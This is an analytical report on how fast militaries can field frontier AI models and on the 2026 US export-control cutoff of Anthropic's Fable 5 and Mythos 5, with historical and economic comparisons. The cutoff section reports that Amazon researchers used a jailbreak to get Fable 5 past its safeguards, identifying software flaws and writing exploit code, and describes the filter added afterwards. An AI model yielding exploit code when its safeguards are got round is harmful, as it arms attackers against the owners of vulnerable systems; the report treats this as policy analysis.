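In its May 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic predicts that a government whose model gains a new ability in targeting, hacking or coordinating drone swarms could field it "in weeks, not years". The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, considers a lead of three to six months almost meaningless to a military, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that once models are good enough, a lead matters less than speed of deployment, access to operational data, links to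 command systems and willingness to use AI in real work. A force that is better at these could quickly cancel out a three-month gap between models.

Anthropic partly agrees, conceding that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. If Chinese models trail by four months, Chinese forces will field better models than American forces if they adopt them more than four months faster. According to The Cipher Brief, Chinese forces are much faster, but it gives no figures for adoption times.

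### Between a model and the battlefield

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), ordered officials to get the latest commercial models to troops within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). That deadline is close to Anthropic's estimate. Hegseth also created a board that can waive the department's rules on testing, contracts and hiring.

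Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Everything around the model takes longer. The table lists what a force needs, with times for the American military, in months and years, from *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

| What a force needs | How long it can take | Does a model update skip it? |
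|---|---|---|
| A contract with a supplier | Varies | Yes, if the contract covers new versions |
| Secure computers | 6 to 18 months, or over 2 years for classified or complex sites | Yes, if the same computers can run the new model |
| Engineers with security clearances | Most of a year per clearance | Yes, if the team is already there |
| Permission to run on a military network | 12 to 18 months | Only if officials accept the earlier approval |
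| Links to data and other software | Varies | Mostly, if the supplier stays the same |
| Tests of accuracy | Varies | No |
| Training | Varies | Partly, because the new model makes different mistakes |
| New tactics and organisation | Often years | No |

Anthropic's estimate is therefore plausible for a force that has already done the slow work and only needs to update a model, but much less plausible for one starting from nothing. Even the Pentagon was far from its 30-day target in mid-2026, when a survey of its decision-makers found nobody who could get permission to run a system in under six months. Open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by about six months, so a force that waits that long for approval may end up with a model no better than one its enemy can download that day.

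Officials can waive a test, but they then learn about the model's mistakes in combat. Kane and Chaudhry give the example of American Patriot air defence batteries, which shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003 and killed three crew members. The batteries' operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system. Hegseth also cut the Pentagon's capacity for testing in May 2025, when he halved the staff of the office that independently tests weapons.

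Some models never reach the battlefield. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon only gives access through the cloud, The Cipher Brief reports, so troops can't build the models into weapons or use them after an enemy cuts the connection. Small drones also can't carry the computers that a frontier model needs. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a former army aviation officer reports that the best object-recognition models that fit on such devices perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. At sea, an open-weight model that runs on a ship's own computers may be more useful than a better model in a distant data centre.

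Changing how a force fights is slower still. The US Army took from 2013 to 2025 to settle on a new fitness test. Steckler expects a major war to remove many bureaucratic and political obstacles, but not all the technical and industrial ones. To build autonomous drones in large numbers, for example, the United States would need to replace Chinese parts with substitutes that don't yet exist. He warns that by the time a war made the changes urgent, it might be too late to make them.

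### Five thousand targets a day

The best-documented military use of a frontier model was in the American air campaign against Iran in early 2026. American forces used Claude inside Maven, a Palantir system that sorts intelligence and helps choose targets. An American intelligence official quoted by Steckler said that staff processed fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven's image recognition, 1,000 a day with it, and 5,000 a day after Claude was added.

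Adding a model to an existing system produced a fivefold gain, which supports Anthropic's view. But American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of 342 a day, and the older image recognition could have supplied nearly three times that many. The extra speed may have helped on busy days and let staff compare more options, but over the whole campaign, something other than the model seems to have limited the number of strikes. Steckler adds that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

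A higher number of targets also does not mean that the targets were right. In army tests in 2024, Maven identified 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. At those rates, Maven would misidentify 2,000 of 5,000 objects, and human analysts would misidentify 800. Kane and Chaudhry point out that these results predate the Iran campaign and that nobody outside the programme can say whether Maven has improved since.

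The Pentagon has also given ordinary staff access to AI through GenAI.mil. The Department of War reports that more than 1.6 million people, out of about three million military and civilian personnel, used the service in its first six months. That figure includes anyone who tried it, however briefly. In June, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that less than half of the staff were using AI and that it was unclear whether the work was any good.

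There is much less public evidence on China. Anthropic says that the People's Liberation Army is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to help with hacking. The Cipher Brief cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, which found that the army's efforts to modernise its hospitals involve DeepSeek's technology. Both sources show that the Chinese military wants these models, but not how well the models work or how long they took to field.

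Drone swarms are probably Anthropic's weakest example. The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of drone guidance systems, called progress on swarming "overstated" in January 2026. Steckler reports that swarms in Ukraine still need at least one human pilot.

### What it cost the Pentagon to lose Claude

In his January memo, Hegseth also ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early March, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon six months to stop using its products. Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified work. Fortune (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, as saying that the department's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised they had no alternative.

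In *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a March Reuters report in Air Force Times, people who worked with Claude described the problems of dropping it. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Developers faced losing the AI agents they had built, and Palantir had to replace Claude in Maven and rebuild parts of the software. Some staff delayed the switch because they expected the dispute to end. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that supplies the government, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

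The move took about seven months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said in September that 90 percent of the work had moved to other suppliers and that Maven had moved months earlier. On October 5, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, and BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had to move intelligence analysis in Maven to other models. According to BBC sources cited in hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), Claude was still in active use for analysing data the week before. That seems to contradict Michael's statement that Maven had moved months earlier, unless the work was outside Maven.

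Seven months is quick for the Pentagon, but it is as long as most estimates of the American lead over China. The Pentagon also had an easier task than a user who loses access overnight, because it could keep using Claude, including in the Iran campaign, while it prepared the replacements.

The replacement models seem to be good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. But he had led the Pentagon's side of the failed talks with Anthropic, so he had a reason to favor the replacements, and the users may have been comparing new ChatGPT models with an older Claude. In March, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok gave inconsistent answers. In any case, most of the known disruption came from rebuilding what people had made around Claude.

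Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, warned in Scientific American that users, having learned where Claude tends to go wrong, might keep checking for those mistakes after switching to a replacement that makes different ones.

How a force connects a model to its work can matter far more than which model it uses. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect it to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, but a few months' lead is unlikely to produce anything close to a twelvefold difference in office work.

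### The atomic bomb, 1945–49

The atomic bomb is one of a few past leads whose length and results are known. The United States first tested it on July 16, 1945, and dropped one on Hiroshima 21 days later. That matches the speed Anthropic expects from AI, but the preparations had taken much longer. The army had formed a special bomber unit in December 1944, adapted its aircraft, trained the crews and moved them to a Pacific island before the bomb was ready. Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, although historians still argue about how much the bomb contributed.

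The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted until the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. It gave the United States much less peacetime power than one might expect. The country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and its leaders did not want to start another war. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948 despite the monopoly, and the Western allies flew in food and coal.

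In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen thinks the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first. He is less sure that coming second made much difference in the Cold War. A lead in AI may likewise be worth far more to a country already at war than to one trying to deter a war.

### Ten months without the U-boat cipher

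A lead of months mattered in the Atlantic in 1942. British codebreakers had been reading German submarines' radio messages, which let the navy steer convoys away from the submarines. On February 1, the Atlantic U-boats switched to an Enigma cipher machine with a fourth rotor, and Britain could not read their messages again until December 13. Codebooks that British sailors had seized from a sinking U-boat in October helped the codebreakers break the new cipher.

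Germany could use this advantage immediately because it already had the submarines, crews and tactics, and only had to change the cipher. In November, the month before the Allies began reading the cipher again, U-boats sank more than 700,000 tons of shipping, their highest monthly total of the war.

But the blackout was only one reason for the losses. In the first half of the year, U-boats sank many ships sailing alone off the American coast, where the United States was slow to organise convoys. German codebreakers were also reading much of the Allied convoy traffic. The ten-month blackout did not decide the war, either. American shipyards eventually built ships faster than U-boats could sink them, and in May 1943 Germany lost about 40 U-boats and withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic.

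The case supports Barczentewicz's view that a few months can do lasting damage, but only for changes that existing forces can use immediately. It also shows that an opponent with enough ships and factories can survive those months.

### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, a technical lead can disappear within weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an artillery shell guided by satellite signals, hit its target about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine began using it. Six weeks later, Russian jamming had cut that to 6 percent.

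Jamming also cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides now steer some drones through a long fibre-optic cable, which a jammer can't affect. Russia used such drones widely in its Kursk region from late 2024, and they helped it attack Ukrainian supply roads before Ukraine had many fibre-optic drones of its own. The few months' lead mattered because Russia could build the drones in large numbers and Ukrainian troops depended on a few roads.

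AI provides another way around jamming. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the strikes remained imprecise. At those rates, getting one drone to its target takes about a fifth as many launches. A company called The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300 per drone. These modules use small, specialised models. Ukraine's drones could not carry a frontier model, so the country gained more from fitting many of them with cheap AI than it would have from a frontier model.

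Such short cycles make a permanent lead unlikely. They also favour a force that can change its equipment every few weeks, which an army with a 12-month approval process can't do, however good its models are.

### Whether a rival can copy the advantage

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) explains why some armed forces adopt an innovation and others don't. A force needs the money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so few navies have them. Suicide bombing costs little, but a group has to organise itself around it.

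An open-weight model is also cheap for a government, so Horowitz's theory implies that the main obstacle to using one is organisational. This hurts the leading country if its armed forces have more to unlearn. Steckler thinks decades of American military superiority have entrenched old habits. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, gives the example of the army's AI scholars programme. Officers who join it are less likely to be promoted, because it takes them away from posts they need to advance. The army therefore drives out people who could adapt models to its needs.

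In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli are more optimistic about the leader's position. They argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. Britain completed the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909. A century later, China was still struggling to match American fighter jets.

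Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* that even stolen plans are of limited help, because a country still needs a long and expensive process of trial and error. They apply this argument to software too, and in a War on the Rocks article they use an error rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of code as an example. A fighter's software runs to millions of lines, and at that rate each million would contain 5,900 defects for engineers to find and fix.

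Their finding does not apply well to the AI model itself. Someone who steals the plans of a jet engine still has to learn how to make its parts, but someone who copies a model only needs chips to run it. Dotterrer makes a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. The physics has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have built a bomb, because governments can keep others from getting enriched uranium, which is much easier to control than chips.

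The finding applies better to the systems around the model. Maven, which the Pentagon has been developing since 2017, depends on American satellites, databases and trained staff. A Chinese commander with a stolen copy of Claude would have none of these. CNAS (2026) likewise expects any edge in model performance to be short-lived, but the contest over computing, energy and networks to last.

But China doesn't need to copy Maven if it can connect a model to its own command systems. A stolen or open-weight model would therefore most help a rival that has already built such systems, because that rival could add the new model in weeks. It would do much less for an army that keeps its data in separate, unlabelled files, as the US Army still did in 2024, according to the manager of one of its AI projects.

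## What happened to users when access was cut off

The Pentagon had months to replace Claude and kept using it in the meantime. In June 2026, users of Anthropic's two newest models lost access on a Friday evening, less than five hours after the company received a government order.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier, on June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was on general sale and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and only a small group of Project Glasswing partners could use it.

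### From a warning to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior officials about this on June 11 (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

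Accounts of the next day differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order only after he refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security.

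The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use either model. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes a log of the cutoff. A script sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 9:57 p.m., but at 9:59 the script got an error message that recommended Opus 4.8 instead.

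Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend to negotiate. On June 26, the department exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got that model back. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on July 1.

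### An old law applied to a running model

American export law covers software and technical information as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law treats that as an export to China. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), explains that the department had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

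The Commerce Department claimed two legal powers in its letter to Anthropic, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One comes from a 2018 act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other comes from a rule that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

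Mayer Brown considers several parts of the order new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The Biden administration had issued a rule on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it before its main obligations took effect.

The department had also published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies took to mean that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer never receives the code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring such remote access under export law, presumably because its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

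For the first time, the department also applied a rule about particular hostile countries to every foreigner. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to serve any foreign user, such as a nurse in Lisbon.

Rozenshtein finds the legal basis at least plausible, but says it depends on what the department was trying to control. The legal case is easiest to make for the weights, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. A control on weights would therefore affect only the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the jailbreak. The department could also argue that certain answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. But that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers. If the department meant to control any use of the model, it is far from clear that the law allows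 this.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a judge to throw out the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

Only ten days before the order, President Trump had taken a gentler approach with an executive order of June 2, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Compliance Week points out that the June 2 order did not authorise compulsory licences. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that the lack of comprehensive federal AI laws leaves the government with "ad hoc legal contortions".

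For a company deciding whether to build on an American model, the lack of published criteria is a bigger problem than the disputed legal basis. The company can judge whether a product is likely to break a published law, but not whether it will prompt an order like this one, which was sent privately to the supplier on grounds that even the supplier says it had to guess.

### Whether the danger justified the order

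Officials feared that hostile users could jailbreak Fable 5 and get the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserved for its Mythos partners. Sacks called the result a working cyber weapon. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned Chinese access in their talks.

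When Anthropic tried to reproduce the Amazon findings with other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. If that is right, the department kept foreigners from getting help that they could already buy from a Chinese company.

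These tests show that one jailbreak gave access to very little, but they can't rule out a worse one. Anthropic itself thinks no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so officials who worried about the next one had reason to.

But the same worry applies to any powerful model. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, they would essentially stop new releases by all frontier developers. In response, an administration official told Axios that other models on the market were less capable than Mythos and so less dangerous.

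Anthropic and the government were closer on principle than their dispute suggests. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and Amodei had argued for this in an essay days before the letter arrived. The company objected to the lack of a legal process with clear technical standards.

### What users lost

Anthropic said the order affected a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Buying the model from another American company gave no protection. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon told its cloud customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. IsDown, an outage tracker, classed the incident as "minor".

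The failure also affected companies such as Netlify, which hosts websites and passes its customers' requests on to AI models. Netlify announced the next morning that requests to Fable 5 were failing, about six and a half hours after Willison's script got its error message. It marked the incident as resolved two days later, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), but nobody could use Fable 5 for another two weeks.

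Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their daily operations stopped mid-task. Customers usually had no claim under their contracts. When a supplier's computers break down, the supplier can repair them and may owe its customers a refund. Anthropic's computers were working, but the law forbade the company to restore the service. Most firms hadn't included this possibility in their plans for supplier failures.

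Some companies may not have known that they depended on Fable 5. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that some software automatically adopts a supplier's latest model. A company using such software could have been using Fable 5 since June 9 without anyone deciding to. The law firm also advised clients to find out which foreign employees could reach the model, even indirectly through an in-house program, because giving them access might count as an export.

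Greenberg Traurig added that moving to another model might require a new review, for instance if a company has promised its customers that it will use particular software.

Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) reports that the British Labour MP Al Carns said hospitals had been piloting the model, companies testing it and researchers studying it. These were all trials, as one would expect three days after a release. Losing a pilot project wastes some of a hospital's staff time. If the order had come a year later, the same hospital might have been using the model to treat patients.

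Access to Fable 5 ended on a Friday night in America and early on Saturday in Europe, so most offices had a weekend to respond before going without it for 12 weekdays. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models worked throughout.

People who defend computer systems had more reason to complain. More than 170 technology executives wrote in an open letter that the order had taken away defenders' strongest tools while China's abilities were advancing quickly. Defenders outside the United States also waited longest for access. When the controls ended, Anthropic and the government were still discussing when Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

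The evidence about lost work in June 2026 is anecdotal. It shows that the cutoff disrupted some businesses, but not how many or what it cost.

### What came back on July 1

Fable 5 returned with a new filter, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the filter stops the technique that Amazon found, in more than 99 percent of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Opus 4.8 answers those instead. As a result, some programmers who paid for Fable 5 got the older model for part of their work even after the cutoff ended.

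Subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, and had to buy credits for it after that. These terms may have had nothing to do with the order. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, because Anthropic could promise only to restore their access as quickly as possible.

The government also changed how new models reach the public. Anthropic agreed to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

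A delayed release is much less disruptive than a cutoff, because nobody has built anything on a model that isn't out yet. But it still leaves everyone without early access using an older model.

### How other governments reacted

G7 leaders met in France the following week. President Emmanuel Macron said that France would not buy models from companies if somebody could "just flip the switch" overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). He welcomed American officials' recognition of the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI (Newsday, 2026).

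Macron was also trying to get the models back. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) describes talks on giving Europeans access through "trusted partners" and reports that Macron had discussed options with Amodei. A buyer who threatens to leave while asking for an exemption probably doesn't have a good alternative yet.

The United States refused Britain's request for an exemption, even though Britain is a close ally. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access to American models. The first exemptions, on June 26, restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations.

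Many politicians concluded that Europe needs its own models. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, made a similar argument, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). But Clemens Fuest, head of the German research institute ifo, estimated that Europe controls less than 5 percent of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75 percent for the United States. Europe can lose access to a model faster than it can close that gap.

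*The Anthropic episode*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Americans lost the models as well, and the government probably targeted foreigners only because export control was the one legal tool it had. This explanation of the motive is convincing but not very reassuring, because it means a government can cut off its allies without particularly intending to.

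Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the signal to others in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though most of its members were American allies. Russia revived its own system, China built a new one, and the three together spent tens of billions of dollars. On this view, even an 18-day cutoff that ends well can drive customers away for years.

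Replacing American AI would be harder than building Galileo, because a frontier model falls behind within months, while a navigation satellite can work for well over a decade. Most of the cost of Galileo came from building it, but Europe would have to keep paying for new models to stay competitive.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The best measurements of what users lose in a cutoff come from an earlier case, Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority blocked it at the end of March because it saw no legal basis for the way OpenAI had collected personal data for training. OpenAI addressed the authority's concerns and restored access on April 28.

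The block began suddenly and applied only in Italy, so economists could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who still had access. If output falls in Italy but not in Austria or France, the block is a likely cause. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) makes this comparison for more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

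One paper reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days after access was blocked, then recovered. It measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. On a normal day, only about 24 in 1,000 programmers in the sample published a release, and the block reduced that number by about 12. Based on the paper's standard error, the true fall could be anywhere from roughly a tenth to nine-tenths. The result held only for programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

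*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced this study a year later. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and looks at four working days before the block and four after it. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small decline in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two working days after the block, and the quality of their work rose too.

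Losing ChatGPT seems to have helped some of its users for a few days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been wasting time on answers they couldn't tell were wrong. They cite a test in which ChatGPT got 52 percent of 517 programming questions wrong, and users missed the errors 39 percent of the time.

*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the same block, found that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7 percent. Both results can be right, because the studies used different measures of output. But they show that even a well-designed natural experiment doesn't give a single reliable figure for what programmers lost.

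Olin Business School's *A cautionary tale* (2023) looked at share prices instead. It compared changes in Italian companies' relative stock market value during the block and concluded that the block had hurt their productivity. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and in April 2023 investors didn't know the block would last only four weeks. Part of any fall may have reflected the possibility of a much longer block.

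Many Italians also found a way around the block. They could use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Searches for "VPN" rose during the block and then returned to normal. In 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky reported a significant increase in the use of such tools, but by 2024 they called their evidence tentative.

If people evade a block, studies of it understate the effect of losing the model. Suppose half of the Italian developers who relied on ChatGPT kept using it through a VPN and lost nothing. An average fall of 8.7 percent would then mean a fall of 17.4 percent for those who stopped using it. Italians also kept access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on OpenAI's technology, so they lost only one of several AI tools.

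The Italian figures are probably too low for a cutoff in 2026. In 2023, programmers asked ChatGPT questions and copied the answers. By 2026, many gave whole tasks to AI agents, and a company that lost its agents had to find people to do the work.

### Company blocks on Chinese users

Companies also withdraw access by choice. OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, but for a time Chinese developers could connect their own software to its models. In June 2024, OpenAI gave them about two weeks' notice that it would block such traffic from unsupported countries, including China, from July 9. Microsoft, which sold the same models through its Azure cloud, said its service for customers in China would not change, so some larger firms could keep using the models.

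Before September 2025, Anthropic barred use from within China, but a Chinese company could still get access through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. That month, Anthropic also excluded any firm more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported country, wherever the firm operated.

A rule based on ownership is harder to evade by legal means, because hiding a user's location with a VPN doesn't change who owns the user's employer. A company that still wants access has to hide its identity or buy from a reseller, as Anthropic says three Chinese developers did before it exposed their distillation campaigns in February 2026.

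It is hard to measure how much these blocks harmed Chinese users, because those who kept their access have good reason to hide it. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic caught suggest that a determined company with money can keep using a model long after its maker cuts off access. An individual programmer or a small firm has less money to pay resellers and more to fear from a sudden ban. A hospital or a bank could hardly build an important service on an account opened under a false identity.

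### Who gives the order

The cases differ in who decided, and this affects what users can do about it.

| Case | Who decided | Who lost access | For how long | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The users' own regulator | People in Italy | Four weeks | VPNs |
| OpenAI's block, 2024 | The company | Developers in China and other unsupported countries | No end date | Microsoft's cloud, resellers |
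| Anthropic's ownership rule, 2025 | The company | Firms mostly owned by Chinese companies | No end date | Resellers, false accounts |
| Fable 5, 2026 | The US government | Everyone | 19 days | None |

Users can lobby, vote against or sue their own government when it orders a cutoff. Italy's regulator also had a specific legal complaint that OpenAI could answer, and it had reason to serve the Italians who wanted ChatGPT back.

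A government has less reason to listen to foreign users than to its own citizens. In June 2026, American customers could turn to American courts and politicians, but British customers had to rely on their government to get them an exemption, which it failed to do. Foreign users were helped in the end because the United States also wanted the dispute over. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

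A company that ends a service usually doesn't have to justify its decision, and users can't appeal. But a customer turned away by one company can often buy from a competitor. That works less well if all the leading companies exclude the same customers, as Chinese firms have found.

Nobody could get around the Fable 5 cutoff, shown in the table's last row, because Anthropic had turned the model off everywhere. A French user could not regain access by appearing to be in Texas. If the company had been able to sort users by nationality, Americans would have kept Fable 5, and some foreigners would have borrowed or bought American accounts.

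A future cutoff may apply only to users of certain nationalities. Companies now have a reason to record their users' nationality, which Greenberg Traurig advises clients to review. In June, a French bank and its American competitor lost the same model in the same hour, so neither gained an advantage over the other. With nationality checks, only the French bank would lose it. A more precise order would therefore leave a dependent country worse off in competition with those who keep the model.

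### Days, weeks or for good

How much work users lose in a cutoff depends on how long it lasts and whether they wait or switch to another model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team loses two hours of work each weekday without a model and half an hour with an older one. Switching to the older model takes a one-time 12 hours of work.

| Length of the cutoff | Hours lost by waiting | Hours lost by switching at once |
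|---|---|---|
| 3 weekdays | 6 | 13.5 |
| 12 weekdays, as with Fable 5 | 24 | 18 |
| 250 weekdays, about a year | 500 | 137 |

Switching saves time in this example if the cutoff lasts more than eight weekdays. In a cutoff as long as Fable 5's, switching itself accounts for 12 of the 18 hours lost. Over a year, it accounts for only 12 of 137, and almost all of the rest comes from having a weaker model. Ease of switching therefore matters more to a user who fears short interruptions, while the quality of the substitute matters more to one who may lose access for good.

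Many users in June could switch within minutes, so they lost little by doing so at once. Firms that needed a regulator's approval had a much harder decision, because they might lose more by switching than from the cutoff.

A permanent cutoff is also worse than the last row suggests, because the daily loss grows if the substitute stops improving.

Nobody knew on June 12 how long the cutoff would last. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding and hoped to restore access soon, which gave users a reason to wait. False reports then circulated online that the models had returned on June 18, and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology adviser to businesses, had to correct its own briefing. Both models were still off on June 22, and the firm told companies to plan for the cutoff to continue.

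## How well a fallback model replaces lost access

Customers who wanted to replace Fable 5 in June 2026 could use an older Anthropic model, another company's closed model, an open-weight model on somebody else's computers, or an open-weight model on their own machines. The fallbacks closest to Fable 5 in ability were also the ones the American government could most easily have cut off next.

| Fallback | Example in June 2026 | Ability compared with Fable 5 | Cost | Who could withdraw it |
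|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older closed model | Opus 4.8 | About 1 month behind | $25 per million output tokens | Anthropic or the US government |
| Another company's closed model | GPT-5.5 | Roughly comparable | That company's prices, plus any changes to the user's software | OpenAI or the US government |
| Open-weight model on a host's computers | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 to 8 months behind, depending on who measures | $3.48 per million output tokens | The host or its government |
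| Open-weight model on the user's machines | GLM-5.2 | 5 or 6 months behind | Chips, electricity and staff | Nobody, once downloaded |

*EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* estimates that GLM-5.2 is four or five months behind Opus 4.8 and five or six months behind Fable 5. The figure for Opus 4.8 follows from these two estimates. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, GLM-5.2 scores between Anthropic models from February and April.

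Fable 5 costs 14 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. Using DeepSeek saves $46.52 on a job that takes a million output tokens, but that saving is gone if an expert who costs $100 an hour has to spend 28 more minutes correcting its work.

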